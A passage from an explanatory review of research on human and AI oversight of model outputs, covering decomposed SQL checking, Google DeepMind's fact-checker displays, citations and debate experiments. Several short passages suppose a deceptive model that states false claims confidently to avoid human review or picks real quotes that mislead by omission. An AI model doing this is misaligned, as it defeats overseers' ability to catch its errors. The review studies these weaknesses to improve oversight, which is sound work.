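If the 22 checks of wrong queries were independent, a difference in error-catching at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But they weren't fully independent, because many came from the same students and together they covered only four wrong queries.

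The students named the actual defect in 12 of their 14 rejections of wrong queries. With DecoVal, they made nine of their ten rejections at the faulty block or at a block that used its result.

The lack of false rejections is encouraging but less certain, because students who wrongly rejected 30% of correct queries on average would still accept six in a row about 12% of the time.

The students took almost twice as long to check wrong queries in blocks as to check them whole. Zhang, Roy and Yang suggest that people who found an error in a whole query could stop, while those using DecoVal still had to judge the remaining blocks. But only four of the 11 people who checked a wrong query whole found the error, so some of the short times must come from people who quickly accepted it. Blocks may have helped partly by making people look for longer, but the study had no group that spent the same extra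 time on whole queries to test this.

### What the models caught

The tests with language models did include a comparison of this kind. Zhang, Roy and Yang had GPT-5.6 Sol judge 305 AI-written queries, 243 wrong and 62 correct, either whole or in blocks. It also judged each whole query as many times as it had blocks, and one rejection was enough to reject the query.

They also tested two other methods. In back-translation, the model turns the SQL into a question without seeing the original question, then compares the two. In the test-data method, the model writes a small database and the expected answer, and software checks whether the query returns that answer when run on the database.

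| Method | Wrong queries rejected (of 243) | Correct queries rejected (of 62) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment, whole | 61 | 6 | 56.9% |
| Direct judgment, whole, repeated | 83 | 6 | 61.4% |
| Direct judgment, blocks | 97 | 8 | 62.7% |
| Back-translation, whole | 43 | 3 | 55.6% |
| Back-translation, blocks | 153 | 26 | 59.7% |
| Test data, whole | 188 | 33 | 60.5% |
| Test data, blocks | 220 | 46 | 57.4% |

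With direct judgment, the model caught 36 more wrong queries when it checked them in blocks, but it caught 22 more just by repeating its judgment of the whole query. Balanced accuracy was only 1.3 points higher with blocks than with repetition. Checking a query in blocks cost about 8 cents, compared with 2 cents for judging the whole query once.

Across three models, checking queries in blocks raised the share of wrong queries caught by 7.0 to 16.9 points. Using smaller blocks, about eight per query, raised it by 27 to 35 points over whole-query checking, but the models then accepted 29 to 35 points fewer of the correct queries. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, balanced accuracy changed by less than three points whatever the block size. Splitting made these two models reject more queries without making them much better at distinguishing correct queries from wrong ones. These results suggest that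 DecoVal's 0.1% penalty for an extra judgment is far too small for these checkers.

GPT-5.6 Sol missed 13 errors when checking block by block but caught them when checking the whole query. In one case, a join kept rows that had no match, and a later grouping step turned each of them into an extra row in the answer. DecoVal put the two operations in different blocks, and each looked right on its own. If the proof's conditions had held, one of the blocks would have been wrong when judged against its own sub-question. So either the model misjudged a block, or the sub-questions and descriptions weren't clear enough about what should happen to unmatched rows. Rejecting a query when either method rejected it caught 110 wrong queries, with only one or two more false rejections than checking blocks alone.

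### Why people did better with queries than with claims

DecoVal's clearest advantage is exact recomposition, but this probably explains little of the difference between the two experiments. The claims in He et al. were mostly lists of facts joined together, so a claim was true if all three of its sub-facts were true. He et al. had also checked the splits by hand. Participants did badly mainly because they often couldn't tell whether a sub-fact was true, or sided with the system when it was wrong.

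Exactness matters more for looser arguments like those in Ought's film-review experiment. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers, but other parts of the review made clear that they were immature adults, one a college graduate. A judge who saw only the quotes had good reason to accept the claim, and more care wouldn't have helped. Ought also could not establish that adding a second level of support helped. With cut-offs chosen to keep out false claims, trees with one level gave the right verdict 65% of the time and trees with two levels 69%.

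A checker can judge whether a DecoVal block is correct from what they are shown, as long as the descriptions are accurate. SQL has a fixed meaning, so a skilled reader can work out what a block does without looking anything up. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. In contrast, participants in the study by He and colleagues depended on documents from a keyword search, and those documents sometimes didn't contain the answer.

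The parts also have to be relevant to what the checker is trying to find out. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks, send people the ones it was least sure about, and then combine the answers. On questions where the model's overall confidence was low, this method raised people's accuracy by 10 points for factual questions that required a search and by 25 points for questions about long texts. It made no difference on three sets of deception-detection tasks. Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about, which didn't help people tell whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Each figure comes from a small number of questions, but the pattern fits the other evidence.

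The checkers' skills also differed. Most of He and colleagues' participants reported little or no experience of fact-checking. DecoVal's volunteers knew SQL, and some could probably have written a correct query themselves with enough time. They were weak overseers only in that they usually missed errors when they saw the whole query. Nobody has tested whether DecoVal's blocks would help someone who can't read SQL, and there is little reason to expect they would.

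The two experiments also gave people different tasks. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had an adviser that was right 70% of the time, so they could do fairly well by following it. They also made the final decision themselves, so they could find a false sub-fact and still accept the claim. DecoVal's users saw no AI verdict, and a fixed rule turned their judgments into a decision. Either difference could have made careful checking more useful in the DecoVal study.

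These explanations are hard to separate with so few test cases. He and colleagues had many more participants than DecoVal, but their evidence about misleading advice comes from three claims, and DecoVal's evidence about how well people catch errors comes from four wrong queries. Adding participants wouldn't show whether either result holds for other claims or queries. A better test would give the same people many exact and loose decompositions, with and without an AI verdict, and give everyone the same amount of time.

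Even a perfect check with DecoVal would show only whether the query correctly expresses the question, not whether the figures in the database are true.

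## Google DeepMind's test of what to show a human fact-checker

Everyone in He and colleagues' experiment saw at least the AI's overall verdict before giving a final answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether people do better without seeing the verdict. Different groups of online workers saw different parts of one AI fact-checker's output, and one group saw the evidence the AI had found but none of its conclusions.

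The workers judged 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

The researchers trained the AI checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, on examples written by people. Like SAFE, which partly inspired it, the checker splits a sentence into claims and searches the web for evidence on each. It then selects the most relevant quotes, explains whether the evidence supports each claim, and rates each claim and the whole sentence. It rates the sentence "accurate" only if every claim is accurate.

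A program discarded any output if a quote didn't match the search results word for word or an explanation cited no evidence. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used the most common overall verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict, which could range from 50% to 100%.

On its own, the AI gave the right verdict on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual workers, who could search the web but saw none of the AI's output, were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of several workers was more accurate than individual workers' verdicts, but still less accurate than the AI's.

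### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. When Jain and colleagues used the workers' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%.

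These figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences, which no person checked. It therefore made about 125 errors on them, more than the roughly 111 it made on the 280 that people checked. Even if the workers had made no mistakes, the combined system would have scored only about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

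### What each display did

Jain and colleagues then compared ten conditions, with about 72 workers in each and nobody in more than one. One group saw no AI output, and the other nine each saw a different display. The displays carried warnings that their contents could be misleading, and all the workers could still do their own research.

The table shows how accurate individual workers were on the 280 uncertain sentences, split by whether the AI's overall verdict was right. "No clear change" means the difference from the unaided group was not statistically significant. Every display that included quotes also included search results.

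| What workers saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotes and reasoning | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Quotes, reasoning and confidence | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Overall verdict | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
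| Overall verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower | No clear change |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Lower | No clear change |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

Search results alone made little difference to accuracy. Jain and colleagues suggest that workers may have ignored them, but this group also spent the longest on each sentence, so it seems more likely that they read a lot of text and learned little from it. Adding quotes selected by the AI did raise accuracy.

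Seeing the AI's reasoning, with or without its verdict, helped workers when the verdict was right, and so did seeing the overall verdict alone. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw either of these did somewhat worse than unaided workers, and at least one of the differences was just short of statistical significance.

When the AI judged a sentence wrongly, workers who saw both its verdict and its confidence did significantly worse than unaided workers, even though its confidence on these sentences was never above 62%.

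The display with two opposing outputs was a simple form of debate. It was the only display whose users scored below the unaided group, though the difference could easily be due to chance. It contained about twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides. The result is therefore weak evidence against debate in general.

### Evidence with and without the reasoning

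In the checker's output for a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, one quote gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 milligrams, and another gives the amount in 100 grams of strawberries as 58.8 milligrams. A worker who sees only the quotes has to compare the two numbers, whereas the AI's reasoning includes the comparison and its verdict states the result. This saves the worker effort when the AI is right, but when it is wrong, the worker gets a wrong conclusion and an argument supporting it.

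Quotes alone raised accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. (One chart caption gives the unaided score as 69.3%, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3%, and only 67.3% fits the split figures.) When workers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, accuracy was 69.8%, not significantly better than with no help. These workers scored 15 points higher than the unaided group when the AI was right and, judging from the other published figures, about 16 points lower when it was wrong.

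Which display is better therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of sentences on which it is right, and people respond to the displays as they did here, average accuracy is:

- with quotes alone, 79.3*p* + 64(1 − *p*)
- with reasoning and verdicts added, 86*p* + 45(1 − *p*)

The fuller display does better once *p* passes about 74%. But once *p* passes about 76%, people would do better still by accepting every verdict without reading anything. The fuller display would therefore be the best choice only when *p* is between about 74% and 76%.

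The evidence that quotes alone work better than the fuller display is weaker than these averages suggest. Quotes alone did not do significantly better than quotes with reasoning and verdicts, though they did do significantly better than no help, the verdict with confidence, and the opposing outputs. The comparison with no help had a p-value of 0.023. With nine displays to compare, there was up to a one-in-five chance of at least one result that strong even if none of the displays had any effect.

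It is also unclear how much the quotes helped people catch errors. Nearly five of the six points gained came from sentences the AI judged correctly. On sentences it misjudged, workers scored 64.0% with the quotes and 61.5% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The safest reading is that the quotes helped people confirm correct verdicts and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. One likely reason they didn't measurably hurt is that the AI can find good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

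### Practised workers

To get enough ratings for majority votes, Jain and colleagues opened the quotes-only display to everyone who had taken part before. These workers' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the rest, this gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 89.3% when the workers were unaided.

Some of that two-point gain was probably due to practice. The unaided ratings came from the first round, when the task was new, while many of the people who saw the quotes had done it before. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with practised workers who had no help. The comparison is rough because the rounds differed in the number of ratings per sentence, but it suggests that practice could account for about half the gain.

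In that later round, the quotes no longer made a clear difference. Unaided workers got 74.1% of the uncertain sentences right, up from 67.3%. Those who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, did significantly worse, at 70.0%. Without the confidence score, the fuller display had no clear effect. The unaided workers may have improved with practice, or less careful people may have dropped out. In either case, a better checker has less to gain from an adviser that is right 60.5% of the time, and would lose more accuracy by following it.

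Paying people to be accurate didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided workers' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong was then 67%, up from 61%. But people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided workers with the same incentive. The benefit of the quotes shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant.

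### An earlier experiment with the same pattern

Si, Goyal and colleagues had already found, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), that correct explanations help people judge claims and incorrect ones make them less accurate. They gave 80 online workers 20 claims each from a set written to be hard to judge. Half the claims were true. Some workers saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search program, and others saw a short explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from the same passages. The explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

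| What workers saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Workers were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and they took about one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, workers who relied on it did much worse than guessing. Simply accepting every explanation would have given an accuracy of 78%.

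The calculation for the DeepMind displays gives similar results. Showing explanations beats showing passages once the explanations are right more than about 70% of the time, and accepting the explanations unread beats both once they are right more than about 73% of the time.

Adding the passages to the explanation didn't reliably fix the problem. Workers took the time to read both, but still got only 43% right when the explanation was wrong, compared with 54% for those who saw the passages alone. With 16 people in each group, these differences are uncertain. Still, reading a wrong explanation may make people judge the evidence less well, even when they can consult it themselves.

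When workers caught a wrong explanation without seeing the passages, it was mostly because the explanation contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled this false, but its explanation placed his death in Massachusetts and his burial in the Bronx, so a careful reader could catch the error without knowing anything about Hughes.

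A false premise is much harder to catch. Another claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, when he was fifth. Asked to argue for the claim, GPT-3.5 repeated the wrong ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia. Workers who also saw the argument against the claim could at least tell that the ranking was in dispute. Seeing both sides made workers less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but it lowered their accuracy by 14 percentage points when the single explanation would have been right.

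The two studies used different baselines. Si and colleagues compared giving people passages with giving them no evidence, so much of the benefit may have come from having something to consult. The workers in the DeepMind study could always search for themselves, which may be why search results alone barely helped them.

### When the checker knows nothing extra

People can also improve on a model's answers without judging its reasons. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a chatbot answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the chatbot did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suggest that this was partly because people used a simple strategy: they gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

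Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions, and a person knows the answers to 20% of them, independent of whether the model is right. If the person answers those and defers to the model on the rest, the pair will score 76% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7), beating the model alone without the person examining any arguments. But if a newer model correctly answers every question the person can, the strategy adds nothing, and the person accepts all the model's errors.

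The evidence for this explanation comes from the length of the conversations. On exam-style questions about factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 messages from the person, and those that ended in a wrong answer averaged 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning the model exposed its errors, one might expect longer conversations to end in right answers more often. However, people probably also ask more about harder questions, which they would get wrong more often anyway. Questions about long texts showed no such pattern, even though people with the chatbot had also done well on them, so the strategy is at best a partial explanation.

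The longer 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* describes two new experiments on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, chosen so that most participants would do little better than guessing. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right on 75% of the questions. In the first experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers. Showing them arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not clearly improve their overall score.

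The second experiment gave people much more time and let them use the web. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it. Half of them received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Freelancers got 73% of the answers right with this guidance and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would have helped, so better questions might have helped more.

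After doing their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who checks a few of them may become more convinced of the conclusion. The effect persisted when people could earn $15 for each correct answer.

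Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as people who saw one. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that seeing no answer is better, but the AI's answers clearly didn't help the people who saw them much.

A checker who knows less than the model therefore needs evidence they can find and understand. The DeepMind workers had no special training, but many of the sentences they checked were about everyday facts that a good quote could settle. Recchia and colleagues had reworded their law and medicine questions so that a search wouldn't turn up the answer directly. A checker then has to work out how a legal rule or medical guideline applies to the case, and often lacks the knowledge to do so. Showing them only the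 evidence would at least avoid giving them a wrong conclusion to confirm, but they might not be able to reach the right one.

### Other tasks and deliberate deception

Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study and now works at the nonprofit Sampura Research, was also a senior author of a much broader follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). Shi, Christ and colleagues collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, plans for AI agents that might be unsafe, and conversations in which an AI might be lying. For each item, they took the most common answer from three people.

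Google DeepMind researchers tested two kinds of help. The first showed people three possible answers from the model, each with a short rationale. The second was a version of Xu and colleagues' subtask method, in which the model divides the question into parts and fills in those it is confident about. The table compares people's accuracy with and without each kind of help.

| | Three answers with rationales | Subtasks |
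|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Model wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change when model right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| All items, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All items, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |

The subtasks look mildly useful in the bottom two rows, yet people who used them corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Shi and colleagues call evidence without verdicts a promising starting point but did not test it.

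Their results also cast doubt on how widely confidence-based routing will work. The model alone was 65.3% accurate, and choosing the right source every time would have raised that to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, even the best routing rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than relying only on the better of the two sources. The DeepMind gain depended on a checker whose confidence tracked its accuracy well.

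Routing would also be risky with a model that was trying to deceive its overseers, because it could state false claims confidently so that they never reached a person. Gemini's errors in the DeepMind study were ordinary mistakes, and nobody had trained the AI checker to hide them.

Judging one sentence at a time would also miss an answer that misleads by omission, like the one that left out a drug trial's placebo result. Evidence-only displays have a similar weakness because the AI chooses the quotes. The DeepMind software checked that each quote matched its source word for word, but it could not detect whether the AI had left out a quote that would have changed the reader's mind.

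## Citations and verified quotes

In a common format, the model attaches a source to each statement. The looser version gives only a link, so the reader has to find the relevant passage. In the strict version, the model copies out the passage, and software searches the source for those exact words. Google DeepMind's fact-checker had to support its verdicts with quotes of this strict kind.

Early systems that showed their sources include OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), which browsed the web to answer questions and cited the pages it used, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), which supported its answers with verified quotes. Sources are now routinely cited by AI search engines and by "deep research" agents, which search the web at length and then write a report.

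Suppose a model states that Marie Curie won her chemistry prize in 1911 and cites a web page. To rely on the citation, a checker needs to know four things:

1. Does the page exist?
2. Does it support the statement?
3. Is it reliable?
4. Did the model leave out evidence that points the other way?

Software can usually answer the first question by opening the link, and it can confirm that a quote is on the page. Deciding whether the quote supports the statement requires a judgment about meaning, but this is often easy because the checker can read the two side by side. Judging reliability takes some knowledge of the source. The last question is the hardest for a weak overseer, because the answer may be in a passage or page that the model never showed.

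### How often citations support the statement

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated the citations in research reports from 14 models. The links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but the factual accuracy of the cited statements was the weakest of the three measures for every provider. Accuracy also fell when the agents searched more, while the links remained just as functional and relevant. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the cited statement is correct.

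Estimates of how often a cited page supports the statement vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives results from two sets of 100 research tasks. In the first set, from 2025, the cited page supported the statement for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search. The second set, from 2026, used tasks from real use of the search engine Perplexity, and the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

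These figures aren't directly comparable. The 2026 scores come from detailed rubrics, with the most penalties in medicine and law. The 2025 evaluation assumed every cited page could be opened, so it didn't test for broken links.

Even at 94%, spot checks would often miss the errors. A report with 50 citations would have about three bad ones, and a reader who opened five at random would find nothing wrong about 72% of the time. At 78%, the report would have 11 bad citations, and the same reader would miss all of them about 27% of the time.

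### Trusting a citation without opening it

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people online ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers with no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those shown citations got links from a web search on the answer, and the rest got links picked at random from other people's questions.

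Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In the main analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random ones raised it by only about 0.13, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether this differed from zero, so the evidence is weak for the abstract's claim that trust increased even when the citations were random.

The design supports their conclusion better than that analysis does. Each citation appeared as a bracketed number, and people could see the web address only by hovering over it. They did this for 193 of 1,976 cited answers. For the other 90%, readers couldn't tell a random citation from a relevant one, so any increase in trust must have come from the bracketed number itself.

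This also makes the gap between relevant and random citations hard to explain. People rated the answers whose random citations they had checked 7.55 on average, less than a point below the rest. That difference would have to be nearly three points for the checked answers alone to cause the gap. People who had checked a random citation trusted later answers no less. The two groups may have differed by chance, particularly since the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent.

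People who checked citations reported lower trust, but this doesn't show that checking lowered it, because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check. Checking a citation in this study revealed only a web address, so people could tell if a source looked irrelevant but not whether the page supported the answer.

Li and Aral (2025) ran a large randomized experiment on AI search and also found that incorrect links raised trust.

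*Who says that's true?*, a university summary from Technion, describes similarly shallow reliability checks. People who used a chatbot often settled for a familiar website name instead of asking who was behind the information. Almost nobody asked the bot to give evidence or explain why it had chosen those sources.

### When sources correct a wrong answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, which may seem to conflict with these results. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. It was right half the time, though participants didn't know this. Theta's answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The table shows how often people gave the right answer.

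| What people saw | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Without an explanation, sources cut agreement with Theta's wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. They also seemed to raise agreement slightly when Theta was right, although that increase could be chance. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, as the AI's reasoning did in the DeepMind study.

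The sources in this experiment were unusually good. All were real and relevant, and they were mostly accurate. By contrast, a human evaluation that Kim and colleagues cite found that popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made unsupported statements.

The researchers had asked Perplexity to justify both the right and the wrong answers, and used the links it returned. Because those pages were mostly accurate, some contradicted the wrong answers they were supposed to support. In the exit survey, 45 people said they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. The citations helped these people because they didn't support the answer, but a model trying to deceive its checker would choose its sources more carefully.

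An earlier part of the study shows how an accurate source can expose a mistake. Sixteen people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One asked how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square, and ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant at first accepted the answer but noticed the error after checking the sources.

These findings are compatible because a citation makes an answer look more credible to everyone who sees it, but can correct only those who use it, and only if the page contains the right information. Kim and colleagues found both effects. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources made people more accurate but also raised their average confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Random links would probably have raised confidence without improving accuracy.

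Most people in this experiment (189 of the 308) didn't open the links either. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. That difference may simply be because more careful people clicked more.

The benefit would also shrink if the AI were more accurate. If people responded to sources as they did here, they would do better to accept every answer without checking it once the AI was right more than about 54% of the time. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so this threshold would probably be higher for easier questions.

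### Judges who depended on quotes

A quote saves the reader from searching the page. Several research groups tested how much a checker can learn from quotes and arguments, using questions about long science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. They chose questions that people usually got wrong after a quick look at the story but right when they had time to read it. The checker had to choose between a right and a wrong answer.

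The first experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed judges one argument for each answer, written by people who knew the story, and the judges didn't become more accurate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added a counter-argument for each side. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with them and 72.2% after the counter-arguments, and the differences were not significant.

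However, these judges could look through the story for up to five minutes per decision, and even those who saw no arguments saw quotes that the writers had chosen for each side. The second experiment therefore tested whether arguments help people who already have the evidence. The group's earlier work had shown that the quotes themselves made judges more accurate.

Two later experiments hid the story from the judges completely. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used people as both judges and advisers. Each adviser had read the story and could write up to 750 characters per turn, including 250 characters of quotes. The software highlighted real quotes so the judge knew they were word for word.

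In some sessions, two advisers argued for opposite answers. In others, a single adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer, which was wrong half the time. The single adviser got twice as much space to keep the amount of text per round the same. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with AI advisers. A program marked a quote as verified only if it exactly matched text in the story. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes. The table shows judges' accuracy in both experiments.

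| Study | Advisers | Judges | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Two opposed advisers clearly helped judges in three of the four comparisons. The exception was GPT-4 in the earlier study, where the difference could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 was unconvincing there when it argued for wrong answers. With GPT-4 as the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. When the only adviser was a person arguing for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. Newer models are probably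 more persuasive than GPT-4, so the results with human advisers may better predict how judges would do with them.

The comparison between human advisers has some weaknesses. Only 19 people took part, six of them from the research team, and the single-adviser sessions began several months after the debates, with a partly different group. The gap between 74% and 84% was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Khan and colleagues found a similar gap with 21 judges who had passed a screening test.

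A single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is also much less reliable than most current models. Both groups chose this setup to represent an adviser that judges can't trust.

Opposed advisers probably helped here because the judges had no other way to see the evidence. They didn't help in Parrish and colleagues' experiments, nor did the two opposing outputs in the DeepMind study, where workers could search the web. A second adviser seems most useful when checkers can't look for the missing evidence themselves.

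### Real quotes for a wrong answer

One question in Parrish and colleagues' second experiment was about an alien ship that has captured some humans and whose main concern is to deliver them unharmed to its masters. In the wrong answer, the masters were bounty hunters.

The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's warning that its masters would be "displeased" if the captives arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters would want this too. The quote is genuine, and the writer defending the right answer also used it, so an exact-match check would approve it in both arguments. But nothing in the story identifies the masters as bounty hunters, and in another passage the ship gives a different motive when it says, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." A judge who saw only the first quote might find the bounty hunters plausible.

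Khan and colleagues found that this kind of omission was the most common reason human judges made mistakes with a single adviser. The adviser was defending the wrong answer, and the judge failed to get the key quotes from it. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the errors with a single human adviser, the judge never got the key evidence.

Judges did worse with a single human adviser than with two who debated, even though single advisers revealed more of the story (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%). Someone defending a wrong answer can supply plenty of accurate quotes and still avoid the passage that would refute it, and a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know what to ask for. An answer made up of true claims can mislead by omission in the same way.

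An opponent who has read the story knows which passage is missing and has a reason to show it to the judge. The opponent can also point out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but the judge has to take this on trust because no quote can prove it. The second expert in Ought's film-review experiment could only use quotes, so they couldn't point out that something was absent from the text.

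The method still depends on the honest adviser finding the right passage. When judges erred in human debates, that adviser had failed to use important evidence 46% of the time. Khan and colleagues' debates had the same weakness. The most common cause of error was a weak case for the right answer, usually because of badly chosen quotes.

### Does the opponent need to reply?

The second adviser could help by replying to the first or just by presenting the other side's evidence. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a test that helps separate these two effects. A model judged single advisers, debates, and pairs of advisers who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments.

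| | One adviser | Two separate advisers | Two debating advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On easy questions, nearly all the improvement came just from hearing the other side. On hard questions, hearing the other side accounted for more than half of the improvement, and the chance to reply may have added the rest. Debates were as accurate with one turn as with two. Khan and colleagues' model judges also didn't become more accurate with more than two rounds.

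Replies may matter more to human judges. In a third of the errors in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, before the advisers could answer the argument that had persuaded the judge. Nobody has shown that another round would have corrected these errors, but it would be an easy safeguard to add.

### Quotes, arguments and persuasion

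Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotes contributed. With GPT-4 Turbo as both adviser and judge, accuracy was highest when advisers were limited to quotes, lower when they gave quotes and arguments, and lowest when they gave only arguments. Free text made wrong answers easier to defend. This fits the DeepMind result that evidence alone helped people at least as much as evidence with the AI's reasoning. However, Khan and colleagues ran this comparison only with a model as judge, and kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find them more natural to read.

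A verification mark also has to affect the judge's decision. The model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes, even though their instructions said not to.

Khan and colleagues also tried to make advisers more persuasive by having them generate several versions of each argument and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. With a single adviser, this made wrong answers more persuasive relative to right ones, and judges became less accurate. When two advisers argued against each other, right answers gained more persuasiveness than wrong ones, and judges became more accurate.

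This result is encouraging for debate, but it also suggests a risk in training a single model to produce convincing citations. A model rewarded for the reader's approval can learn which accurate quotes to show and which to leave out. However, the result comes from selecting among arguments, not from training the advisers. Khan and colleagues also caution that their models had already been trained to be honest, so a deliberately deceptive model might behave differently.

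The stories also make the task easier than ordinary fact-checking because a story is always right about its own events, so judges never had to ask whether the source was reliable. On the web, both sides of a dispute may find real pages that support them, and each quote would pass an exact-match check. The advisers could also read the entire source. Khan and colleagues leave open how well debate would work on scientific questions, where the evidence is spread across a large literature.

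### Letting readers see more of the evidence

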